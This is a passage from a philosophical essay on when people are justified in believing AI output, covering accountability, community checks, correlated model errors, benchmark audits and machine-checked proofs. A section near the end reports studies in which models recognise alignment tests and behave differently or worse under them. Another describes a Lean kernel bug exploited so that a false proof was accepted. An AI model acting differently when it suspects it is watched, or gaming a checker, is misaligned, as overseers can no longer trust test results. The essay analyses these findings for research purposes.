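Koskinen also seems to ask too much of the person who vouches. In a published exchange with her, *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters 2024) argues that trust in AI-based science does not require full transparency. Customs officers vouch for sniffer dogs, although they could not explain in detail how a dog tells heroin from coffee. An officer needs to know how often her dog is wrong and what conditions confuse it. That is less than an engineer knows about a microscope, so she can take responsibility for less. She can say that the dog is usually right in places like this one, but not that it is right about a particular suitcase.

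### Belief without anyone to blame

A thermometer cannot be held accountable, but it gives people good reason to believe that it is cold outside. Sparrow and Flenady would say that its manufacturer has vouched for it. That is usually true, but someone who finds an old thermometer in an abandoned house can test it in melting ice and boiling water and then trust its readings without relying on the manufacturer. So justified belief does not always require someone to vouch for the source.

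The thermometer comparison is of limited help to users of AI, because few of them can run a check like the ice test. A thermometer measures one thing, whereas a chatbot answers questions about almost everything, and most people ask it about things they don't know. Their evidence that it is accurate has to come mainly from people who have tested it, and vouching matters because it is how that evidence reaches them.

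Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, mention a boy with chronic pain who saw 17 doctors without getting an accurate diagnosis. His mother then entered his medical records into ChatGPT, which gave her one. Although nobody had vouched for that answer, she was right to take it seriously. The story is much weaker evidence that parents should believe such answers, because newspapers rarely report on parents whom a chatbot misled.

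### Vouching for a machine

Developers are the obvious candidates to vouch for AI, but companies that offer general chatbots mostly decline to do so. They warn users that the system can make mistakes and that anything important should be checked. The maker of a system that only reads heart recordings can offer more assurance, because it can test the system on that one task.

Users can vouch too, as a doctor does when she signs a report that an AI system drafted. Sparrow and Flenady worry that people will end up answering for claims they could not verify. If someone challenges the doctor's diagnosis and she replies only that it came from the machine, she excuses herself but gives no reason to believe it. Sparrow and Flenady do not require her to know how the machine works. It may be enough that a person with a record of sound judgment has watched it perform well over time. The wider community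 decides who is qualified to vouch and can revise that decision, as later courts can overturn earlier rulings. Other people may also have a say in how an output should be used. When police use a predictive system to justify arrests in a minority community that they have long over-policed, engineers' testimony that the software works does not settle whether the police should act on its output.

Having a person sign for an AI's output is sensible, but the signature can easily become a formality. Suppose a doctor has to sign 240 AI-drafted reports in an eight-hour shift, or one every two minutes. If she can catch most errors in that time, her signature is a good reason to believe a report. Otherwise, the patient learns from it whom to complain to, but almost nothing about whether the diagnosis is right. When someone accepts responsibility for an output, that adds to the evidence for it only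 if they know something about its accuracy or do something to improve it.

### Accountability and care

Accountability may matter only because it makes people careful. Álvarez and Espinosa develop Paul Faulkner's theory of testimony in this direction. A speaker who knows that someone depends on him has a reason to be honest, partly because people who get caught lying lose their reputation and more. They cite Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who argue that a system can make assertions only if people can sanction it. For that, listeners must keep track of its credibility, the system must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn think that current language models can meet the first two conditions but not the third. A developer may lose customers when its model is wrong, but nothing bad happens to the model.

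If sanctions matter because they produce accuracy, other things that produce accuracy should work too. Suppose the company that made the patient's AI system went bankrupt last night, and no one now answers for the system. She has lost any hope of compensation, and the system will probably get worse over the years as hospitals change their equipment and nobody updates the software. But this morning the software will read her recording exactly as it would have yesterday, and she has no less reason to believe the result.

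Accountability has an advantage in unusual cases that is hard to replace. A doctor who could lose her licence has a reason to take extra care over a strange heart recording, even one unlike anything in her training. A system's test results are weak evidence of how well it will read such a recording. So a patient with an unusual heart has a better reason to want an accountable source than a patient with a common complaint. This holds only if the extra care helps, and many careful doctors have been wrong about rare diseases.

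This advantage depends on the speaker having something to lose, which is not what Sparrow and Flenady mean by accountability. A cardiologist on her deathbed has no career left to protect, but she can still testify, and her diagnosis seems no less worth believing. Sparrow and Flenady can say that she is still the kind of being that people can hold responsible, but this is also true of every liar. Accountability in their sense might determine who can testify, but it does not help a patient work out which testimony to believe.

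### Mizrahi and Hauswald on responsibility

Mizrahi denies authority to anything that cannot take responsibility, and also calls large language models "bullshit machines". Following Harry Frankfurt, philosophers use "bullshit" for talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. Rico Hauswald, whose account of authority Mizrahi was criticising, replied with "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective.

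People who don't care about the truth tend to be unreliable because they care about something else, such as impressing their listeners. A thermometer doesn't care about the truth either, but that is no reason to doubt it. Likewise, if testing has shown that a model is accurate on some subject, its indifference to truth is no further reason to doubt it on that subject. That indifference is a stronger reason for doubt on subjects nobody has tested, especially if developers trained the model to please its users.

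Mizrahi's argument about responsibility also needs the premise that an authority must be accountable, which Hauswald's account denies. Ian Bell, in the thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, reads Hauswald as counting anything that indicates the truth strongly enough as an authority, and objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on the tree's age. But reserving the word "authority" for sources that can answer a range of questions would exclude tree rings, as it excludes thermometers, so the objection does little to support Mizrahi's argument.

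### Testimony, quasi-testimony and analogy

Philosophers have proposed several ways to classify AI output. One is "quasi-testimony", a term Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller suggested in 2020. In their definition, a machine's output is quasi-testimony if people designed the machine to produce output that listeners find sufficiently like testimony, and if the output conforms to a standard that resembles or derives from the standards for testimony in the same setting. Their example is a recorded airport announcement. A passenger who hears that her flight is boarding not only predicts from past announcements that this one is probably right, but also expects it to be right in the way she expects staff to do their jobs.

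Álvarez and Espinosa object that the airport case does not carry over to chatbots. Someone at the airport is responsible for the announcement, but nobody decided, or could have predicted exactly, what a chatbot would tell a particular user. They conclude that the resemblance to testimony is only superficial. This seems hasty, because developers can train a model towards accuracy without predicting its exact words, just as parents can teach a child to tell the truth without predicting exactly what the child will say. The objection does show that a chatbot user has fewer people to complain to than the airport passenger has.

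Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, prefers to widen the concept of testimony to include AI, which would make quasi-testimony unnecessary. Philosophers who define testimony by the speaker's intentions will resist this, and it isn't clear how either side could persuade the other, since each can define the word as it likes.

Bell doubts that new definitions help with the questions people actually have, such as which of two AI systems to believe. New definitions can also leave out interesting cases. In 2024 Freiman defined "AI-testimony" as output from a process in which no human is directly involved. Bell imagines a student who has several language models each write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks the best one and hands it in as her own. Her professor realizes she didn't write it but still learns something about Soviet media from it. Because the student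 chose the essay, it might not count as AI-testimony under Freiman's definition.

Bell instead proposes reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human witness or expert, without claiming that it is one. Drawing on Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science, he argues that it is probably right to defer to an AI system if it shares certain features with experts, those features justify deferring to experts, and no difference between the two undermines the analogy. For example, an expert's track record matters because it shows how likely she is to be right. An AI system's track record shows the same thing, so people can choose between two AI systems partly as they choose between two experts.

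The method works well for track records, but it cannot settle whether accountability matters. Bell says that deference to an expert does not seem to depend on whether she has intentions or can take part in relationships of trust. Koskinen denies this about colleagues in science. Anyone who uses the analogy has to decide first, on other grounds, whether this difference between AI systems and human experts undermines it.

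### Informants on some subjects

Most users do not stick to any of these classifications. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) distinguishes informants, whom people question and hold to standards, from mere sources of information. People treat a thermometer as a mere source, checking whether it works without arguing with it. But they argue with chatbots, complain when the answers are evasive, and accept "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction. In Brandom's terms, they treat the chatbot as if it took on and withdrew commitments.

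But when a chatbot says that it finds a problem interesting, the same people often dismiss this as a pattern from its training text. Petruzella points out that the chatbot also learned the date of the Battle of Hastings from its training text, and nobody dismisses the date for that reason. He thinks people stop treating AI as an informant just when its testimony might oblige them to care about its interests.

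An obvious objection is that people can check the date of a battle but can't directly check a model's report of its feelings. Models also learn about history from historians' research, whereas what they read about feelings describes human feelings and not their own. Petruzella concedes that this is a real difference. He answers that nobody can check human reports of feelings from outside either, and that researchers might find indirect checks, such as comparing a model's reports with its behaviour or with activity inside it. He also makes the fair request that sceptics say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

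The reply seems good enough on the main charge, though. It is consistent to believe a source on one subject and not on another if it has a good record on the first and nobody has been able to establish a record on the second. Petruzella is more persuasive about denials. Many people ignore a chatbot's statement that it has feelings but accept its statement that it has none. Training shaped both statements, so if its reports of feelings are worthless as evidence, its denials are too.

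### Why journals do not accept AI as an author

In January 2023, after several researchers had listed ChatGPT as a co-author, *Nature* announced that it would not accept a language model as an author, because authors are accountable for their work and AI tools cannot be. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, adopted the same rule that year. The committee requires authors to contribute substantially to the research, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to answer for the work. A model can do much of the research and writing, but the committee holds that it cannot be responsible for the paper's accuracy, integrity or originality.

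These rules resemble what Sparrow and Flenady recommend. Researchers may use AI if they disclose it, and the human authors answer for everything it contributed. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) defends a similar principle for people who hand part of their thinking to AI built into their own bodies or brains. It argues that researchers who do this remain just as responsible for mistakes in the final product, though they may sometimes share that responsibility with the group that designed the technology.

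The rules do not, however, support the claim that AI output is worthless as evidence until someone answers for it. They allow a paper to rest on an AI system's analysis and leave readers to judge how good that analysis is. They also do not ensure that the people who sign the paper have checked the analysis. Authors who include an AI-generated analysis despite being unable to follow one step are still accountable for it. A reader deciding whether to believe the conclusion would do better to find out which step that was and how anyone tested it, which she cannot learn from the list of authors.

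## Whether community checks are more than evidence of reliability

A second cardiologist who reads a patient's heart recording could play any of three roles. She might correct a mistake, making the final diagnosis more likely to be right. She might provide evidence about the first reading without changing it, as when a hospital has its cardiologists recheck 500 old recordings and publishes the error rate. Or her agreement might be part of what justifies the diagnosis, so that an unchecked diagnosis would lack part of its justification no matter how reliable its source was.

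Community checks can improve an AI system's answers without giving people evidence that the answers are reliable, or do the reverse. If a hospital quietly corrects its AI system's mistakes, patients get better diagnoses, but those who never hear of the corrections have no new evidence that their diagnoses are right. Publishing the error rate without changing anything else would give patients evidence about how reliable their diagnoses are, but it wouldn't improve them.

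Community checks would have value apart from reliability only if they were part of what makes a claim knowledge. Kusch thinks people make something knowledge by agreeing on it. Longino accepts this role for community checks in part, because she requires scientific claims to have survived criticism as well as to conform to their object. She also relies on criticism to correct mistakes. Sparrow and Flenady take a similar view when they demand that someone vouch for a machine's output. Goldman judges a practice by whether it leads people to true beliefs, so he needs checks only to correct mistakes and to provide evidence, which is how he treats credentials and consensus. Durán likewise counts scientists' debates and replications among the indicators that a system is reliable.

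### A reliable source with no record

Laurence BonJour's *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980) contains the best-known objection to caring only about reliability. Norman, an imagined clairvoyant, is completely reliable on certain subjects but has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour holds that Norman is still not justified, because the belief is a hunch from his own point of view and accepting it is irresponsible.

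Many people share this reaction, and it carries over to software. Suppose the patient downloads an app from an unknown developer. The app is right about 99% of heart recordings, but nobody has tested it. If she believes its diagnosis, she seems no better off than Norman.

In *Internalism and Irrationality*, Wallis replies that BonJour's cases wrongly assume that a person's own perspective is easy to separate from the psychological processes that produce her beliefs. Goldman gave a different answer in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), arguing that Norman ought to reason that he would have noticed some sign of such a power if he had it, and so give up the belief. The patient could likewise reason that a developer with such an accurate app would surely have published a test. Goldman's answer gives the right verdict on both cases, but to reach it he has to admit that what a believer knows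 about a source's reliability matters, as well as the reliability itself.

BonJour's case still gives little support to the third job. Norman lacks evidence that his hunches are reliable, but he could collect it without anyone's approval by writing down his next 100 hunches and checking them against the news. If 98 were right, he would have good reason to trust the next one, even if nobody else knew of his power. Approval from a society of clairvoyants that had not tested him would not help.

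The patient cannot copy Norman's method, because she has only one case, her own heart, and no independent way to learn the right diagnosis. In practice she therefore cannot do without a community check, but she needs it only as evidence of reliability.

### A careful community that was wrong

Extra heartbeats like the patient's are associated with a higher risk of sudden death in people who have had a heart attack. In the 1980s, cardiologists commonly gave such people drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and most specialists therefore expected the drugs to save lives. These specialists had journals, conferences and demanding examinations, and they followed the evidence they had.

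The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the drugs with a placebo. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported that 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two common drugs died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo, so the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

The cardiologists' agreement gave patients a good reason to believe their doctors, since specialists who study a treatment for years and agree about it are usually right. The agreement was good evidence that the drugs were safe, but it did not make them safe, and in this case the evidence was misleading.

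Some doctors thought it unethical to give patients a placebo. If the profession had refused to allow the trial, it would have looked the same to an outsider in 1988, with the same journals and near-unanimity. But its agreement would have been worth much less, because its members would have gone on agreeing whether or not the drugs killed people. Agreement is good evidence when people would probably have stopped agreeing if they were wrong. An outsider can sometimes check this by finding out what happened to the last person who disagreed.

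Members of a closed community may not be to blame for their beliefs. Goldman's *Strong and Weak Justification* (1988) describes someone in a scientifically ignorant culture who predicts the outcome of a battle from the zodiac, as everyone around him does. Goldman calls this person's belief weakly justified, meaning that he is blameless although his method is unreliable. That seems right, but a general who wants to win the battle has no reason to consult him.

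Longino could answer that neither case refutes her view, because the closed profession fails her norms and Norman's notebook is not scientific knowledge until other people have examined it. Requiring that examination is sensible in science, since Norman may have counted vague hunches as successes. But this justifies the requirement as a way to catch mistakes and reassure readers, which Goldman can accept.

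### Whether the public's trust is part of authority

Some philosophers think the public's approval matters too. Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik (2025) start from a disagreement over COVID-19 vaccines for children aged 12 to 15. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended them, while the British vaccine committee did not, citing uncertainty about safety. Giubilini and colleagues argue that there is no impartial standpoint from which to judge which experts are more often right, and that experts can form majorities for bad reasons, such as money or reputation. They conclude that in matters affecting the public's interests, nobody has expert authority unless the public trusts them as an expert. They say experts should earn this trust through humility, honesty and openness about uncertainty.

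Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, rejects the conclusion. He argues that a long-standing consensus among people who have scrutinised one another's work is much more than a majority vote, and that the public's trust adds nothing to it. His example is the old theory that bad air causes disease. Even if its defenders' books seemed humbler and more honest than those of the scientists who blamed germs, readers would have no reason to believe them about disease. Likewise, if the American agency had been very humble and the British committee arrogant, this would not have settled whether the vaccine was safe. Watson thinks everyone, including other experts, should suspend judgment in such a case.

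He also doubts that openness reliably produces trust. After the release of climate scientists' emails from the University of East Anglia, many people mistook normal scientific behaviour for misconduct. In another case he cites, British consumers made fairly reasonable estimates of how safe a genetically modified food was, but their confidence fell sharply when they heard that the government was satisfied with its safety.

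Watson seems right about what people should believe. If authority required public trust, an AI system that read heart recordings better than any cardiologist would have no authority while the public distrusted it, and might gain some from an advertising campaign that made its readings no more accurate.

Giubilini and colleagues have a better case when experts tell people what to do. Watson himself describes a patient whose surgery would relieve chronic pain but keep her from her grandchildren for six months. The surgeon knows more than she does about the pain, but not about how much those six months matter to her. Vaccine advice also depends on how people weigh a rare side effect against missed school, so advisers have to learn what the public cares about. This makes the public a source of information about its own values, but doesn't give it a veto over who counts as an expert.

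### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

If community checks matter mainly as evidence of reliability and as a way to correct errors, a layperson still has to interpret that evidence. Goldman listed five things a novice can consider when two supposed experts disagree: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, how third parties rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records. His list was meant for human experts and works differently for AI.

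Arguments lose the most value as evidence of reliability when the speaker is a language model. Goldman counted quick, smooth replies to objections as a tenuous sign that a speaker had already thought about them, but a language model replies this way on every subject.

Third-party ratings include credentials such as degrees and licences. Goldman treated these as a form of agreement, because examiners pass students who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. Exam results are weaker evidence of reliability for a language model than for a doctor, because the model's abilities are more uneven, as Kelly and colleagues found, and its training data may have included the exam. A regulator's approval of a system that reads heart recordings is stronger evidence than a language model's exam results, provided the regulator reviewed tests of that task.

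An AI system has no career to advance, but its developer has an interest in selling products. A novice can ask who made the system and whether they trained it to be accurate or to please users. The answers may help her decide how much to believe chatbots in general, but they are less useful for choosing between two chatbots, because both developers probably want her to keep using their products.

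A track record is the best evidence of reliability available to a novice. She can judge one without already knowing the right answers because, as Goldman pointed out, a claim she can't check now may be one she can check later. She can't check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, for example, but she can look at the sky on the day. Track records are easier to build for AI systems, because testers can give a system 10,000 heart recordings in an afternoon, and no cardiologist would agree to be tested on that many.

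### Agreement between sources

Agreement is the easiest of the five kinds of evidence to collect, since anyone can ask a second chatbot. Goldman warned against simply counting the people who agree, and gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. For another person's agreement to count, she must be more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. A follower who sometimes catches the guru's mistakes therefore adds some evidence, even if she has not investigated the claim from scratch.

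Suppose three sources each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right another 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so adding the second and third sources does not improve accuracy. If they act as one source on half the questions and independently on the rest, the majority is right 84.8% of the time.

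The difference is greater for someone who sees all three give the same answer. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, that answer is 98.5% likely to be right when the sources are independent, about 86% likely in the mixed case, and 80% likely when they always err together. She sees the same three answers in each case, so she needs other evidence of how independent the sources are.

The errors of AI models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match about 33% of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes even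 when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, and that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves.

Human experts also learn from the same textbooks, and most cardiologists made the same mistake about the drugs. So the 60% figure does not show that three chatbots are worse than three doctors. But it does mean that a patient who gets the same diagnosis from three chatbots can't multiply their error rates to find the chance that all three are wrong. Disagreement among the chatbots is still a useful warning.

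### Reputation

Most people choose whom to believe by going on what others say, without working through anything like Goldman's list. Jarczewski (2025), in *Wiser Together*, defends this habit. In his example, someone with a question about medieval Catalan reliquaries asks Thomas rather than Martin, because people she knows believe that Thomas has a doctorate in art history and has answered similar questions well. She has not checked this herself, but other people have done some of the checking for her. Jarczewski compares reputation to the signs in a metro system, because good trains are little use to passengers who can't find the platform.

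Jarczewski argues that the function of reputation is to signal who knows what, and that the practice survives partly because it has done this well enough to help communities. On this view, a reputation is second-order evidence, meaning evidence about how good other evidence is, and further evidence can override it. He accepts that reputation often overrates people from privileged groups and misses newcomers.

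The argument depends on users finding out about mistakes. A plumber whose pipes leak will soon lose his reputation, but a chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle may keep its reputation, because most people who ask don't find out that the date was wrong. They notice at once whether an answer is clear and polite, so AI reputations may reflect pleasantness more than accuracy, except on tasks like programming, where users often discover mistakes the same day. Companies also give successive models similar names, so a new model can inherit the reputation of an old one even though the two fail on different questions.

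### How many mistakes reviewers catch

Researchers can measure whether checks correct errors by planting mistakes in a paper and counting how many of them reviewers find. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) did this in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*. They put eight weaknesses into a paper that the medical journal BMJ had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned reports mentioned about two of the eight on average. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, made no real difference to how many they found.

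In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, one after another, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training helped only slightly.

At the first of these rates, a reviewer catches about 29% of major errors. Three reviewers working independently would together catch about 64% if every error were equally easy to find. In practice they would catch fewer, because some errors are much harder to spot than others. The figures may understate how many errors reviewers notice, since someone who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list a third. Even so, an author cannot assume that an error is absent just because three reviewers did not mention it.

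AI reviewers have been uneven as well. For *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), Liu and Shah wrote 13 short computer science papers with one deliberate error each, and GPT-4 found 7 of the errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) used a harder test, with 83 real papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error. These models are now old, and the original authors and reviewers had already missed the errors in the second study, so the AI figures can't be compared with the human ones.

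A false alarm takes an author an hour or two to resolve, while a missed error can mislead readers for years. This is a reason to add AI reviewers even if they are often wrong, as long as someone has time to deal with the false alarms. The most useful model for a human reviewer is one that finds the errors she misses, which may not be the model with the highest score.

### Who decides which answers are right

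AI track records also depend on people's checks. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. Three expert engineers independently vetted each problem. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and the change must pass automatic tests that the model cannot see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the set. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked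 for.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, were faulty. A programmer who did everything the problems asked might therefore have scored no more than about 84%. The best models scored about 81%, so faulty tests may have caused much of their apparent remaining weakness. But the scores were also inflated, because models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

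OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, marked 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, while teams of engineers checking the same material marked 249. The engineers were more likely to notice tests weak enough to let incomplete solutions pass.

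The audit counts against the idea that agreement makes an answer right, although the dependence of these scores on people's judgment may seem to support Kusch. Three experts had approved each test, but other engineers later showed that some tests were wrong by pointing to working code that failed them. This correction was possible because the first experts could agree about a test and still be wrong.

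Sometimes the community settles the answer. In November 2017, American heart specialists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, which raised the share of American adults with the condition from about 32% to about 46%. A system that classified a reading of 135/85 as not high became wrong, although neither the software nor the patients had changed. The specialists did more than provide evidence, because they decided what counts as high blood pressure. But their definition doesn't determine who will have a stroke, so a patient who wants to know her risk should look for a system that researchers have tested on how well it predicts strokes, not on how well it applies the label.

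### Tests that models recognise

Even with a perfect answer key, a test measures only how a system behaves while being tested. Unlike heart-reading software, a language model can infer whether it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases.

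A model's suspicion that it is being tested is an undercutting defeater for its test results, though how serious it is depends on whether the model then behaves differently. A person who suspects that a shop has cameras may be honest anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic scored 43% of its own audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2 as cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The post's complaint that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect is fair, because users need both to adjust a test result.

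In a study described in *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI tested whether its models respected warnings and found that they behaved worse when they suspected a test, though one might expect the opposite. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in the test with their behaviour in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

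The gap seems to be partly due to what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six models and the situations were only roughly matched. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so a customer could use the test to choose between two models even though it gave the wrong success rate for both.

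Testers can make their tests harder to recognise. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a method in which a new model answers real, anonymised conversations that users had with an older one. A model identified standard safety tests as tests at least 98.9% of the time, but it mistook real conversations for tests only 5.4% of the time and labelled replayed ones as tests about as rarely. The researchers also used both methods to predict whether various kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a model's release. Their predictions were right 92% of the time with replayed conversations and 54% of the time, close to chance, with standard tests.

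These studies measured conduct, such as deception and ignoring warnings, and factual accuracy may not shift by the same amount. A hospital concerned about accuracy can compare the system's diagnoses of the hospital's patients with what doctors later found. This takes months and misses patients who never return, but it checks the system's ordinary work, so there is no separate test for the system to recognise.

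## Machine-checked proofs and what persuaded mathematicians in 2026

A model that recognises a test can behave differently during it, but it cannot make an invalid step in a proof valid. In mathematics, perhaps uniquely, people who can check every step therefore don't have to take an AI's word. But some of the most important proofs that AI systems produced in the autumn of 2026 were far too long for anyone to read, and mathematicians had to decide whether to believe them anyway.

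### The dispute of 1979

Philosophers first argued about such proofs because of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to more than a thousand cases and having a computer check them.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepted the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was changing the meaning of the word "proof". Mathematicians had expected to be able to go through a proof from start to finish, and nobody could do that with the computer's part. People who believe the theorem rely partly on a report that a computer ran a program and got a particular result, which resembles the report of an experiment. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius called Simon that they accept "Simon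 says" as a justification. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, except that people have good independent grounds for thinking computers reliable.

In the same year, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a proof on paper does little by itself to make a theorem believable. Mathematicians come to believe the theorem by reading the proof, explaining it to colleagues, simplifying it and using it in other work, which also exposes mistakes. The three were attacking plans to prove computer programs correct by machine. They expected such proofs to be too long and dull for anyone to study and use in this way, so a printout marked "verified" should give little reassurance.

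For decades few people had to take sides, because machine-checkable proofs took so much work to write. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* notes that the four-colour theorem had no such proof until 2005. Language models can now do most of that writing.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is software that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. In Lean, the most widely used one, a small part of the program called the kernel starts from a few axioms and accepts only steps that follow by fixed rules, so it rejects a proof with a gap. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that proof assistants are an older and much more literal kind of software than language models.

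Because the kernel checks every proof, the prover's reliability hardly matters. A model that fails 999 times in 1,000 can still produce a valid proof, because the kernel rejects the failures. If the kernel has no bugs, no number of attempts will get a false theorem accepted, whereas someone who keeps trying to persuade people of something false will eventually find an argument that convinces them.

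On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it only because of a bug in the kernel's handling of certain complicated definitions. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report, according to the account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

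Mathematicians guard against such bugs by running a proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. But according to the release note published with the fix (Lean, 2026), an independent checker called nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

Having two checkers protects better against accidents than against a person or an AI system searching for a bad proof that both will accept. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in a million. It would almost certainly reject a single bad proof from a mathematician, but a system that submitted ten million would get about ten accepted.

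Even with a perfect kernel, people have to check that a proof adds no extra axioms, since a proof that assumes the theorem will pass. This is easy, because Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. Checking that the formal statement means the same thing as the theorem is harder. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The general definition of a prime in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, counts −3 as a prime among the integers. Someone who used that definition carelessly would be claiming only that every even number is the sum or the difference of two primes, and Lean would accept a proof of this weaker claim.

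In a discussion on Lean Zulip (2025), Lean users' chat forum, Violeta Hernández distinguished a proof that tricks the software from a proof of the wrong statement. Checking with extra kernels helps only with the first kind of proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He published it as a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, with no ordinary mathematical paper. Reading it at a line a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would take about 145 years.

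In a four-page note, Alpöge said that he was not yet an expert in the parts of the claimed proof that Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He expected the Lean code to settle any doubt. He later agreed with critics that the code was "full of garbage", but pointed out that it compiled, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

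Lean's users already had a standard for judging such a release. On 12 November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, the Xena Project, had published four conditions that a Lean proof should meet. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct because it met all four. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints their joint statement, which describes the following checks.

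| Condition | How people checked it | What the answer mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted the version in Mathlib | People's judgement |
| The library compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file | A reliable process, repeated |
| The library proves that statement and not a similar one | Two programs compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement | A reliable process |
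| The proof is valid | Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers went through the exported file | A reliable process |

Two of the independent checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that, assuming standard set theory, they cannot accept a false proof. These proofs directly address worries about bugs like the one in July.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his own checks, described in the Japanese report *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (HeadTopics, 2026). He compiled every file without an error. The checker Nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three. Another checker, lean4lean, initially reached its limit on computing steps in five files but passed them when he raised the limit. He found no axioms beyond the three that Lean normally uses. A Russian report, *Гипотеза Римана*, adds that some of his runs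 were still going on 22 November, so the communities had not waited for all of them to finish.

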